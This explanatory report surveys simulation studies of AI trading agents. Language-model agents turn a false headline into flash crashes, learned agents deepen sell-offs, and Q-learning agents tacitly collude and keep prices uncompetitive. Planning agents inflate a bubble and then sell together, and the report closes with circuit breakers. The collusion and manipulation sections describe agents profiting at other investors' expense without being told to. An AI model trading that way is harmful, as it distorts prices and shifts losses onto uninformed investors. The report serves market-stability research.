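In simulated markets, a few hundred agents can turn one false headline into a crash, or nearly double the depth of a crash that has already begun. Nobody appears to have documented learned agents doing this in a real market, so the best evidence comes from two simulations published in September and October 2026. Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in a single share, using agents with the selling habits of three real language models. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated years of automated wealth management, in which agents manage clients' portfolios.

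### How three models sell

Wang and Saxena began by measuring how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They told each model that it held 300 shares of a large company and asked for one order. The 108 situations differed in the company, the price change over the last five minutes, and whether the model had just bought the shares or was losing 3% on them. Half of the situations also included an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. Each model responded to every situation three times.

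When they saw the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. The models differed much more when the price fell without any news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the price had dropped 6% and it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall when it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold when it was losing money.

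### How much selling the market can absorb

The simulated share is always worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is below that and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar of difference. Each order moves the price directly, by up to five times as much after a volatile minute as in a calm one. This effect is included because liquidity thinned in a similar way in the real crash of 2010.

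These settings make it easy to estimate how far a steady sale will push the price down. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price falls until the value traders are buying 200 a second, which happens at $2.50 below value. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes therefore lowers the price by about 2.5% (2.6% in the simulation). Selling the same shares in four minutes means selling 500 a second, which should lower the price by about $6.25.

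Each agent holds 300 shares and makes one decision every four minutes, roughly the time a published trading agent took to decide. The agents don't all decide at once, but 400 of them hold 120,000 shares in total and can sell them all within four minutes. To save time, the simulation used the selling rates measured earlier instead of running a language model for each decision. Wang and Saxena ran each setup 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

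### One false headline

Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, only one of the 50 runs ended in a flash crash. Raising the number to 150 crashed the market in 30% of runs, and 200 agents crashed it in 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents followed. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought.

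Steady selling by 400 agents would explain a fall of only about 6%. The rest of the fall probably happens because each agent sells all 300 shares in one order, and several orders can arrive within a few seconds. Two other tests support this explanation. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, although 400 still did. When the agents took anywhere from one to ten minutes to decide, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

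Wang and Saxena also checked their shortcut by letting Luna itself make each decision after the headline, using prices the agents' sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, as it had with the measured selling rates.

### A crash that starts elsewhere

Agents can also deepen a crash that somebody else starts. Wang and Saxena simulated a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 crash. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market and 23.7% with 800. DeepSeek tends to sell when the price is falling and its position is losing money, so each agent's sale makes the next agent more likely to sell.

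The 17.3% fall was the largest among the three models. The fall was 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2% with Luna agents. So a market full of one model's agents can be much more fragile than a market full of another's, even if both kinds of agent sell on bad news.

When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall grew to 35.9%, because they sold earlier and left the value traders less time to buy.

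### Why the exchange pause did not start

American exchanges already have a circuit breaker for individual shares. The "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan bars trades outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes. For large companies' shares, the band is usually 5% on either side. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

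Wang and Saxena added a 5% band to their market, and the false headline didn't trigger a single pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The band was based on the average price over the last five minutes, so it moved down as the price fell. If a share has traded at $100 for five minutes, for example, the lower edge is $95. If the share then trades at $94 for two and a half minutes, the average drops to $97 and the lower edge to $92.15. A fall spread over four minutes can therefore go well past 5% without the price staying at the edge for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause.

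Trading paused about twice per run in the crash that started elsewhere, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

The real rule might work slightly better because its band follows a falling price less closely. The reference price changes only after at least 30 seconds, and only if the new average is at least 1% away. But the simulated share's price moves as easily as a thinly traded share's, and most shares outside the large-company indices have a 10% band, which a fall to $91 might never reach. A crash like this in a small company's shares could therefore easily fail to trigger the real pause. The simulation is weaker evidence about large companies' shares.

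### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then tested controls that don't depend on the language model's judgment. One freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. Another stops an agent from trading once it has lost more than 3%. A third lets agents act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

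| | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmation by a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The loss limit works less well after the headline because many agents sell before they have lost anything. The freeze works in all three cases, but the agents' own trades sometimes trigger it when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, triggered it 2.4 times.

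A freeze could also stop investors from selling a share whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, so investors who sold near the bottom did worse than those who held. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

These results depend on the freeze stopping mainly sellers. The freeze applies only to the agents, so the value traders keep buying. A freeze that also removed buyers' bids, as firms' automatic shutdowns did in 2010, might do more harm than good.

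The design of the loss limit matters even more. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past a 3% loss, so the selling loop's *k* had risen above 1. The agents all had the same stop-loss rule with the same threshold, and no language model decided on any of these sales.

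### From a view to a trade

Kohli's simulation separates such rules from the models' opinions. Its agents manage portfolios of cash and shares in 20 large American companies. To create realistic market conditions, Kohli drew blocks of about 20 trading days at random from 33 years of real returns (1990 to 2022), which preserves the tendency of bad days to cluster. Each agent goes through four steps:

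1. It forms a view of how well each share will do. Part of this view is common to all AI models, part is specific to one company's model, and part reflects the individual client. Recent price trends also influence it.
2. It chooses an allocation. Each client has a normal share of money in stocks, between 30% and 90%, and the agent moves some of it towards the stocks it prefers. It updates this plan only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after big market moves.
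3. It runs a risk check every day. Half of the agents sell when their portfolio becomes too volatile, and 30% halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
4. It trades, normally on the same day.

Suppose a client normally keeps 60% in stocks and the agent caps the portfolio's volatility at 12% a year. If stock market volatility doubles from 20% to 40%, the portfolio's volatility rises from 12% to 24%, and the agent sells half the stocks. Other agents with the same rule will sell at about the same time, even if their models rate stocks differently.

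Kohli calculated the effect of these sales on prices using a formula that fits many records of large real trades. In this formula, the price change grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much only doubles the fall.

### Adoption mattered more than concentration

Kohli found that, in the worst 1% of cases, the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days by 0.62% when they held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. The drop grew more slowly than the agents' share mostly because of the square-root formula. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once did about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as a traditional robo-adviser with the same views that reviewed each client once a month.

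Everyday volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so someone watching only that measure would have missed the danger.

Market-wide selling did not increase when more clients relied on the same company's model, even when all of them did. Kohli attributes this to opinions mostly moving money from one stock to another. If a million agents prefer an oil company to a bank, they buy the first and sell the second, which can badly distort both prices but has little effect on the market as a whole. Agents following a volatility rule sell both stocks, which adds to market-wide selling.

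A faulty model did more damage when more agents used it. Kohli made one company's model too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if 80% of agents used that model, and by 0.19% if 10% did. Spreading agents across several companies therefore limits the damage from one company's mistake, but it didn't help when every company's model received the same false signal. The market then fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% regardless of how many companies there were.

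### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets, with agents holding 5% of the market and most clients using one company's model. The table shows how much each remedy changed the worst falls caused by the agents, not the market's total fall.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI companies | no change |
| Views that depend more on the individual client | 6% larger |
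| Spreading each sale over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limiting agents' trading on days when it is very heavy | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different risk thresholds and settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. It also cut the worst falls by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried.

The best remedy depends on the selling rule. When every agent used a volatility rule, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65% and spreading out sales cut them by 19%. All the agents see the same market volatility, so it helps if they react at different levels. When every agent sold after a 15% loss, spreading out sales cut the worst falls by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different amounts in stocks already reach a 15% loss at different times, and the main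 problem is that each agent then sells half of its stocks at once.

Kohli also looked at what regulators should monitor. Across 240 simulated economies with random settings, an index based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the differences in the worst falls in the second half of a run. How concentrated the AI companies were in the first half didn't help to predict those falls.

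### Replaying the crash of 2020

Finally, Kohli replayed real crises with agents added. In early 2020, the 20 stocks fell 39.7%. If agents had held 10% of the market, the fall would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The three remedies together reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points, but with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

The effect was much smaller in other crises. Agents deepened the 1998 fall by about 2.5 points and the 2011 fall by 1.8. In 2008 and 2022, they didn't deepen the fall, because they sold early and began to buy back before the market bottomed. This kind of selling is most dangerous when prices fall fast.

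The real crash already included selling by similar rules, which complicates the 2020 estimate. Vassallo, Hermans and Kostka (2020), in *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off*, cite an estimate that funds worth up to $2 trillion used some kind of volatility strategy. They concluded that these funds probably contributed to the price movements of March 2020, but that it was hard to measure how much. Kohli's replay adds the agents' selling to these funds' selling. This makes sense if agents trade alongside the existing funds, but it overstates the effect if agents replace them.

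The assumed 10% is also far above today's level. According to Robinhood's earnings call, its customers held about $250 million in agent accounts in October, less than 0.001% of the value of the American stock market.

### Sharing a model and sharing a selling rule

The two simulations seem to give conflicting results on whether it matters which model the agents use. In Wang and Saxena's, whether a crash got deeper depended on the model, while in Kohli's, using one model or ten made no difference to market-wide selling.

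Differences in what triggers a sale explain most of the disagreement. In Wang and Saxena's market, the language model controls selling, so agents that share a model also share a selling rule. In Kohli's, the model picks stocks and a separate risk rule triggers sales. Agents with the same stop-loss will then sell together even if their models differ, and copies of one model may not sell together if their risk rules differ.

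Different models can also react to the same event in the same way. When Wang and Saxena mixed their three models, the headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents, because all three models sell on bad news. In the crash that started elsewhere, 400 agents deepened the fall to 12.8% with the mixture, compared with 17.3% when they all followed DeepSeek. A third of the agents in the mixture followed Luna, which doesn't sell just because the price is falling.

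Variety among agents can also make a crash worse by introducing a dangerous trading rule. Wang and Saxena gave each agent one of five investor personalities, such as a long-term saver or a trader who follows trends. Fewer agents then sold on the headline, so 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs. But the Luna agents that were now trend-followers sold as the price fell, and 400 Luna agents deepened the other crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. Without the personalities, Luna agents had not deepened it.

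Kohli's finding that shared opinions don't cause market-wide selling also partly follows from the study's design. The agents always start from the client's normal share in stocks, and their views change it only modestly. An agent that could move everything into cash whenever its model became pessimistic would behave more like the agents in Wang and Saxena's market. Kohli set how similar the agents' views were using Ross and colleagues' finding that models' trades are about half alike, but nobody has measured how often real agents would all want to leave the stock market at once.

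Agents can also share a setting that isn't a trading rule, such as the order in which their prompt lists their options. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, Li (2026) varied this order for copies of three small models that could borrow money to buy a digital token. Markets in which every agent saw "borrow more" first ended with 58% more debt than markets in which every agent saw "sell and repay" first. No lender lost money during the runs, but when Li calculated the effect of a sudden price fall on the final accounts, lenders' losses were about four times as large in the markets with more debt. Using three models added limited variety, because one made 86% of the purchases on credit and another never traded.

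### How much depends on the assumptions

The size of Wang and Saxena's crashes depends heavily on how much the bargain-hunting value traders buy. When they doubled that buying, 200 DeepSeek agents no longer caused a crash after the headline, though 400 still did. The crash that started elsewhere shrank to 4.6% without agents and 8.6% with 400. When they halved the buying, that crash was 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400. The value traders always know the share's true value and never run out of money, which makes the simulated market safer than a real one in a panic. But it is also more fragile in one way, because no new buyers arrive when the price gets very low and people who notice that the news is false can't step in.

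The simulated agents also hold far more money than real ones. Each has $30,000 in one share, while the average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,700 in total. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times as deep, would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But those 1,500 agents would own $45 million of a single share, equal to 18% of all the money in those accounts. A crash of this kind is therefore more plausible in a tiny company's shares, or after these accounts have grown a lot.

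Kohli's results depend on the square-root formula, which keeps a wave of selling from growing without limit. When Kohli made price falls proportional to the amount sold and gave every agent a risk rule, the worst agent-driven fall rose from 3.1% at a 5% market share to 10.5% at 20%. In another test, where liquidity fell more sharply in bad markets, one of three simulated economies collapsed. The model represents other investors only through the formula, so nobody in it can spot a wave of automatic selling and buy the cheap stocks or sell ahead of it.

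The exact figures are also uncertain because Kohli averaged only a few runs for some of them. The worst agent-driven fall is 1.41% in one part of the paper and 1.95% in another, for what appears to be the same basic setup. The comparisons between remedies are more reliable because Kohli tested them on identical markets. But Kohli worked alone as an independent researcher and used Claude to help develop the simulation and draft the paper, so it would be valuable for someone else to check the published code.

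The agents in both simulations never learn from a crash. Wang and Saxena's agents sell at the same rates in every run, and Kohli's agents follow their risk rules throughout. A real agent that learns might adapt by buying from panicked sellers, which would make crashes shallower, or by selling before everyone else, which would make them start sooner.

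## Can learning agents collude or manipulate prices without being told to?

Learning agents have colluded and manipulated prices in simulated markets without being told to. Agents that could not communicate and sought only their own profit traded less than competing agents would, which kept profits high for all of them. Agents that could plan ahead pushed a price above fundamental value and then sold together. Both groups found their strategies by trial and error, unlike the agents in the simulations by Wang and Saxena and by Kohli. Nobody appears to have documented learning agents doing either in a real market.

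### How Q-learning works

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total profit from taking that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards, with later profits counting for less. Here is an invented table for an agent that can place a small or a large order:

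| Last period's price move | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 100 | 98 |
| Large | 90 | 92 |

The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate in its row, so after a modest price move it places a small order. Sometimes it explores by picking an action at random, though less often as training goes on. After each trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the new situation)

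The learning rate α is the weight on the new experience, and ρ is how much a dollar next period counts compared with a dollar now. Suppose α is 0.01 and ρ is 0.95. After a modest price move, the agent explores with a large order and earns $7. The order helps to cause a large price move, so the agent is now in the second row, where the best estimate is 92. The entry for the large order changes from 98 to

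0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × (7 + 0.95 × 92) = 97.96.

The $7 was a good profit, since $5 in every period would justify an estimate of 100. The estimate still fell because the trade left the agent in a less profitable situation. The agent has no information about why that situation is less profitable, or even about the existence of other agents.

### Two agents with the same news

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where Q-learning agents trade a new asset each period. The asset pays out at the end of the period, like an option on its last day. In the basic version, two agents know exactly what the asset will pay. They trade alongside noise traders and a group of investors who ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing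 the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders.

Each agent's buying raises the price for both of them. For example, suppose an asset usually pays $100, the agents know that this one will pay $112, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. Without noise traders, the results would be:

| | Shares bought | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents compete | 400 each | $108.00 | $1,600 each |
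| The agents act as a cartel | 300 each | $106.00 | $1,800 each |
| One agent cheats on the cartel | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

In the first row, neither agent can earn more by changing only its own order. In the second, both earn more, but each could earn even more by cheating. A cartel can therefore last only if cheating reduces an agent's later profits, or if the agents never learn that cheating is profitable. Dou and colleagues found that agents reached high profits in both ways, and that the amount of noise in the market determined which.

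### Punishment in quiet markets

When noise traders placed only small orders, the agents earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. This extra profit was about three quarters of what a perfect cartel would gain. In the example, each agent would buy 350 shares and earn $1,750.

After training the agents, the researchers disturbed the market to see how they would respond. An unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order did not change what the agents did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both agents to trade more aggressively in the following period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the one after that. The researchers also forced one agent to trade too much for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but then both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

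Edward Green and Robert Porter described this kind of arrangement for human cartels in 1984. Members can't see one another's sales, so they cooperate until the price moves too far and then compete for a while. The agents could do something similar because their tables included the previous period's price and value. When the researchers removed the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

The agents learn the punishment without planning it. Early in training, when all agents act at random, large orders earn the most, so the agents settle on them. As they compete, their estimates of what large orders earn fall. Through occasional exploration, they then learn that small orders earn more after a modest price move. When both agents place small orders, the price again moves modestly, so they keep placing small orders. After a large move, they still estimate that large orders earn the most,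 so they return to competing for a period or two.

### Bad luck in noisy markets

When noise traders placed much larger orders, each agent could infer little from the price about what the other had done, and the punishment disappeared. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, it made a gain and the other didn't react. Yet both agents still normally earned more than they would have by competing.

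Dou and colleagues trace this to how Q-learning responds to luck. Suppose a large order earns $6 on average and a small one $5, but the results of large orders vary a lot. If noise traders buy at the same time as the agent, it pays too much and loses money. A few such losses might lower its estimate for large orders to $4. It then switches to small orders and tries large ones too rarely to correct the mistake. If good luck instead raises the estimate to $9, the agent keeps placing large orders, and their average results bring the estimate back to about $6. Only underestimates last, and they affect large orders most because the results of those orders depend more on luck.

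An agent that makes this mistake alone earns less, but when both make it, they trade less, the price stays further from the asset's value, and both earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the learned punishment "artificial intelligence".

The mistake shows that a learned trading agent can develop a bias that doesn't come from humans. These agents started with a table of numbers and had never read human writing or copied a human trader. They act as if they dislike risk, although nobody rewarded them for caution.

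This caution can make a market steadier or more fragile, depending on which choice looks safe. In his slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang (2025) mentions his simulations of speculators who could attack a currency. Q-learning agents attacked less often, which prevented crises. In *Ex Machina*, by contrast, the cautious choice was to withdraw money early, which made the fund more fragile.

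Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some economists would not call the result in noisy markets collusion, because no agent punishes another. They call any outcome collusion if agents earn more than they would by competing and each could gain for one period at the others' expense. Their definition doesn't require communication or intent, which regulators have traditionally looked for.

### The cost to the market

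In both quiet and noisy markets, the more the agents profited from holding back, the less liquid the market was and the further prices were from fundamental value. In the example, the price is $4 below the asset's value under competition, $5 below when the agents buy 350 shares each, and $6 below under a perfect cartel.

Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of noise orders. By this measure, cutting each agent's order from 400 shares to 350 makes the price 23% less informative. In a 2024 draft, they describe a paradox in quiet markets, where informative prices help agents collude by letting them detect each other's trades, but the collusion makes prices less informative.

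Most of the agents' profit came from the investors who ignored the news. In one noisy market, these investors lost 88 units per period on average and the noise traders lost 20, while the two agents gained about 54 each.

The agents react too little to news, so their collusion makes prices less accurate without making them swing or crash. It can still threaten stability indirectly, because a forced sale has a larger price impact in a less liquid market, and that raises the *k* of the selling loop.

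### Market makers that stop undercutting

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, found a similar bias in agents that supply liquidity. In their simulation, a share is worth either 0 or 4 with equal probability, and two Q-learning market makers each quote a price without knowing the value. Clients arrive one at a time, and each buys a share from the market maker with the lower price if that price is low enough. Clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, so a market maker breaks even at a price of 2.68 rather than at the share's average value of 2.

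After a million clients, the two market makers had settled on matching prices in all 1,000 runs. The average was 4.97, almost twice the competitive price. They couldn't have been punishing each other for price cuts, because they had no record of earlier prices.

At a price of 5.00, each market maker earns 0.30 per client on average. Either could win every sale and earn 0.59 by cutting its price to 4.90, but the profit from a single client varies so much that it is weak evidence of this. At 4.90, the profit is 0 if the client doesn't buy, 0.90 if the client buys and the share is worth 4, and 4.90 if the client buys and the share is worth nothing. A market maker would therefore need roughly 140 tries to be reasonably confident that 4.90 was better. Each one explored each price only about 90 times in the whole run, mostly early on, when the other market maker's price was still changing.

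Markups grew when clients' demand or the share's value varied more, because the results were then harder to learn from. Smaller price steps could also make trading more expensive because they spread the market makers' exploration over more prices, even though they make undercutting more profitable.

After training, the researchers also changed how volatile the share's value was. The market makers quickly raised their prices when volatility rose but left them unchanged when it fell. The lower risk increased profits at the current price, which reinforced the agents' choice of that price. This suggests that trading could stay expensive without justification after a volatile period ends.

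More exploration would lower prices, but the agents' owners have little reason to encourage it. Exploring means quoting many unprofitable prices. An agent that explored more would win extra sales by undercutting the other agent, but only until the other agent cut its price too, and then both would earn less.

### Creating a bubble and a crash

The agents in these experiments learn from past results but have no model of how the market will develop. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes what can happen when agents also plan for how their current trades will affect later prices. It is the second paper from Dou's work with Goldstein and Ji. The market in the paper contains trend-followers, arbitrageurs with limited ability to bet against a wrong price, and a few informed speculators.

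When the asset's fundamental value rises, the planning agents buy aggressively together and push the price above that value. The trend-followers respond to the rising price by buying too. The agents then sell together, and the price falls back to fundamental value. In his slides, Goldstein calls this fall a "crash-like reversal". The agents profit at the trend-followers' expense. The strategy can also work in reverse, with the agents pushing the price below fundamental value and then buying.

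Unlike the rational speculators in De Long and colleagues' model, who also bought ahead of trend-followers, the planning agents have to coordinate, which is difficult for two reasons. First, once the bubble is large, an agent can earn more by selling everything first than by keeping to a plan to sell gradually. Suppose two agents each bought shares at an average of $105, and the price is now $120 for a share worth $110. If both sell gradually, each might get an average of $115. If one sells everything first, it might get $118 and leave the other with $112. Second, if an agent breaks the plan before a large bubble has formed, the others have no good way to punish it.

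The agents overcame both problems with a more complicated version of the first paper's price-triggered punishment, without communicating or being programmed to manipulate the price. Goldstein reports that ordinary Q-learning agents behaved differently in the same market, so the ability to plan ahead made the market less stable.

This is a clearer case of learning agents causing a crash than either of the two simulations of mass selling. The agents create the bubble and end it because doing so is profitable, without a false headline, faulty model or forced sale.

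But it works only when there is enough trend-following. If the trend-followers learned from their losses, they might trade less or stop following trends, which would leave the planning agents with nobody to exploit. Giving the arbitrageurs more capital should also limit the bubble. However, Ouyang and Sui found that many language-model traders expect price rises to continue and buy accordingly. If such traders become common, they could supply the trend-following that planning agents need.

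### Could it happen in a real market?

Training in the first paper took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. An agent that traded once a second during New York's trading hours would need more than three years to complete 20 million periods and about 8,500 years to complete 50 billion. Hao Yang doubts that firms would train agents for so long or have enough data. Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train trading agents in simulated markets, just as developers train self-driving cars on virtual streets.

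This reply explains where the training time could come from, but the agents in the experiment also learned by trading with each other. Real firms would train their agents separately, in simulators that contain only a guess at what rivals do. These agents would first meet in the real market, probably after most of their exploration had ended, so they might not respond to each other's trades in the way that makes the punishment strategy work.

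Agents don't need to train together to learn the bias against large orders. An agent that learned it alone in a noisy simulator could bring it to the real market. Shorter training would probably make the bias worse, since the agent would have less time to correct its mistakes. According to HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the learning market makers might need billions of trades to become more competitive, and real markets change too quickly for that.

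Hao Yang also points out that real market conditions vary, while the rules of these simulated markets stay the same throughout training. This weakens the case for learned punishment, because agents would have to relearn what a suspicious price move looks like, but it may strengthen the case for the learning bias. In another version of the experiment, Colliard and colleagues sent two clients in a row before revealing the share's value. The market makers could set the second price according to whether the first client had bought. This gave them less practice with each case, and their prices for the second client were even less competitive.

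The agents' tables cover far fewer choices than a real market offers. In the first paper, each agent could choose among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. In the example, this range is 290 to 410 shares, and two agents choosing from it at random would each earn about $1,740 on average, 68% of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel profit. High profits alone are therefore poor evidence that the agents learned to cooperate.

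In quiet markets, the other tests answer this objection, because agents with the same choice of orders earned no extra profit once they couldn't see the previous price. The evidence from noisy markets is less direct, but Colliard and colleagues' experiment is a useful second check. Their market makers could choose any of 139 prices from 1.1 to 14.9, yet in every run they settled on the same price as each other, usually between about 4.2 and 5.7. They had clearly learned something by then, although they stopped learning too early.

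Even so, the list of prices the agents can choose from could affect the result. Liyan Yang (2025), in *Discussion on "Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets"*, warns that such agents can be sensitive to their starting estimates and get stuck on a price that is better than similar ones but not the best available. He suggests letting them try prices outside the original list.

### More agents and better competitors

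Two agents can keep profits high relatively easily. Dou and colleagues tested up to nine and found that as the number grew, profits moved closer to the competitive level and prices became more informative. In quiet markets, profits began to move only with the fourth agent. Colliard and colleagues also found that adding market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level. Collusion is therefore less likely in a share traded by hundreds of independent agents than in an asset with only a few dealers.

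High profits should also attract competitors who don't use Q-learning. Liyan Yang notes that a person who understood Colliard and colleagues' market would always beat the agents in it, which makes it hard to explain why anyone would use them. Such a person could quote 4.90 when the agents quote 5.00 and take all their business. In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, an outsider could trade more aggressively than the agents without being punished. In the quiet market, the agents would punish an outsider who did this, but if the outsider continued, the agents would end up competing most of the time.

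Competitors could be slow to arrive, though. An outsider would first have to discover that prices were uncompetitive, which noise hides even from the agents themselves. Real markets are too complex for anyone to understand as fully as a researcher understands a simulation, which is a reason to use learning agents. The outsider would also need the same information and equally fast systems.

Colliard and colleagues note that their results fit Brogaard and Garriott's (2019) finding that Canadian shares became more liquid as more high-frequency market makers began to trade them. In standard theory, two market makers are enough to bring the price down to the competitive level, so further entrants shouldn't matter. They still matter in the simulation because an agent can learn more easily that undercutting is profitable when it has more rivals. But the Canadian pattern could have other causes,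 such as differences in speed or costs between firms, and it doesn't show that those firms used learning agents.

### Goldstein's claim about validity

People in laboratory experiments may behave differently than they would outside. Goldstein argues that with AI agents "such concerns are unlikely to arise", because the agents don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. He concludes that the results are quite credible as a guide to real markets.

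He is right that a Q-learning agent can't distort the results by trying to please the experimenter or by taking more risks when the money isn't real. The argument is weaker for language-model traders, since several of the models Saxena and colleagues tested recognized a classic market experiment from its instructions.

The larger doubt is whether the simulated market is like a real one. This matters because, in Dou and colleagues' simulations, the same kind of agent punishes its rival in a quiet market, ignores it in a noisy one, and earns less extra profit when there are more agents. To predict what such agents would do in a particular market, researchers would need to know how noisy it is, how many of them trade there and how they learned, but researchers can't yet see which traders use such agents.

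The first paper makes a more modest claim than Goldstein does. Dou and colleagues call the paper a proof of concept and say that later work should use more advanced learning methods and simulated markets fitted to real data. Their experiments are good evidence that learning agents can collude without communication or intent, but can't show how often this would happen in practice.

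## Which safeguards suit markets with many learned agents?

Existing safeguards are best at slowing a sudden fall and stopping one faulty program. They help much less when many programs that are working correctly sell at once. The law on collusion may not cover agents that never communicate. Regulators wrote most of these safeguards after a crash, for human traders or programs that followed written rules.

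### Pausing a falling market

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Brady Commission recommended them. They now pause trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
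| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The current thresholds date from 2013. They have triggered trading pauses four times, all in March 2020 and all at the 7% threshold. The Flash Crash of 2010 didn't trigger the earlier thresholds, because the Dow fell about 9%, just short of the lowest one.

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which pauses trading in individual shares, was a response to the flash crash of May 2010. It usually limits price moves to 5% or 10%, but allows 20% for shares priced between 75 cents and $3. Small companies' shares, where a modest number of agents could do the most harm, therefore get the loosest protection.

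During a pause, the exchange collects orders, giving buyers time to arrive, and then restarts trading with an auction at a single price. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause was enough to steady the futures market, where fast programs did much of the trading. That would be too short to affect a language-model trader that takes four minutes to decide. A five-minute pause would allow about one decision, which might be to send another sell order to the auction. Longer pauses help mainly if someone uses them to find out whether the bad news is true.

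Pausing trading in single shares can also disrupt the prices of funds that hold them. On August 24, 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 American shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and arbitrageurs normally keep its price close to the basket's value. With some of the shares paused, the arbitrageurs couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

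### Does an approaching pause speed up selling?

Traders who fear being unable to sell during a trading pause may sell before it starts, which makes the pause more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the market has fallen 6%, from 100 to 94, and a fund needs cash today. It can sell now at 94. If it waits, it will get 96 if the market recovers, or 90 if trading pauses and then reopens lower. The fund should sell now if it thinks the chance of a pause is above one in three. Its sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a pause, which gives the next fund more reason to sell.

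*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market that closes when prices fall to a set threshold. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't sell while the market is closed, so they sell beforehand. In the model, the circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the threshold and raises the chance of reaching it.

The evidence on price limits from real markets is mixed. On the Taiwan exchange, where reaching a limit could hold a share's price there for the rest of the day, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led only to a short auction. A likely explanation is that traders have less reason to rush when a pause lasts only a few minutes.

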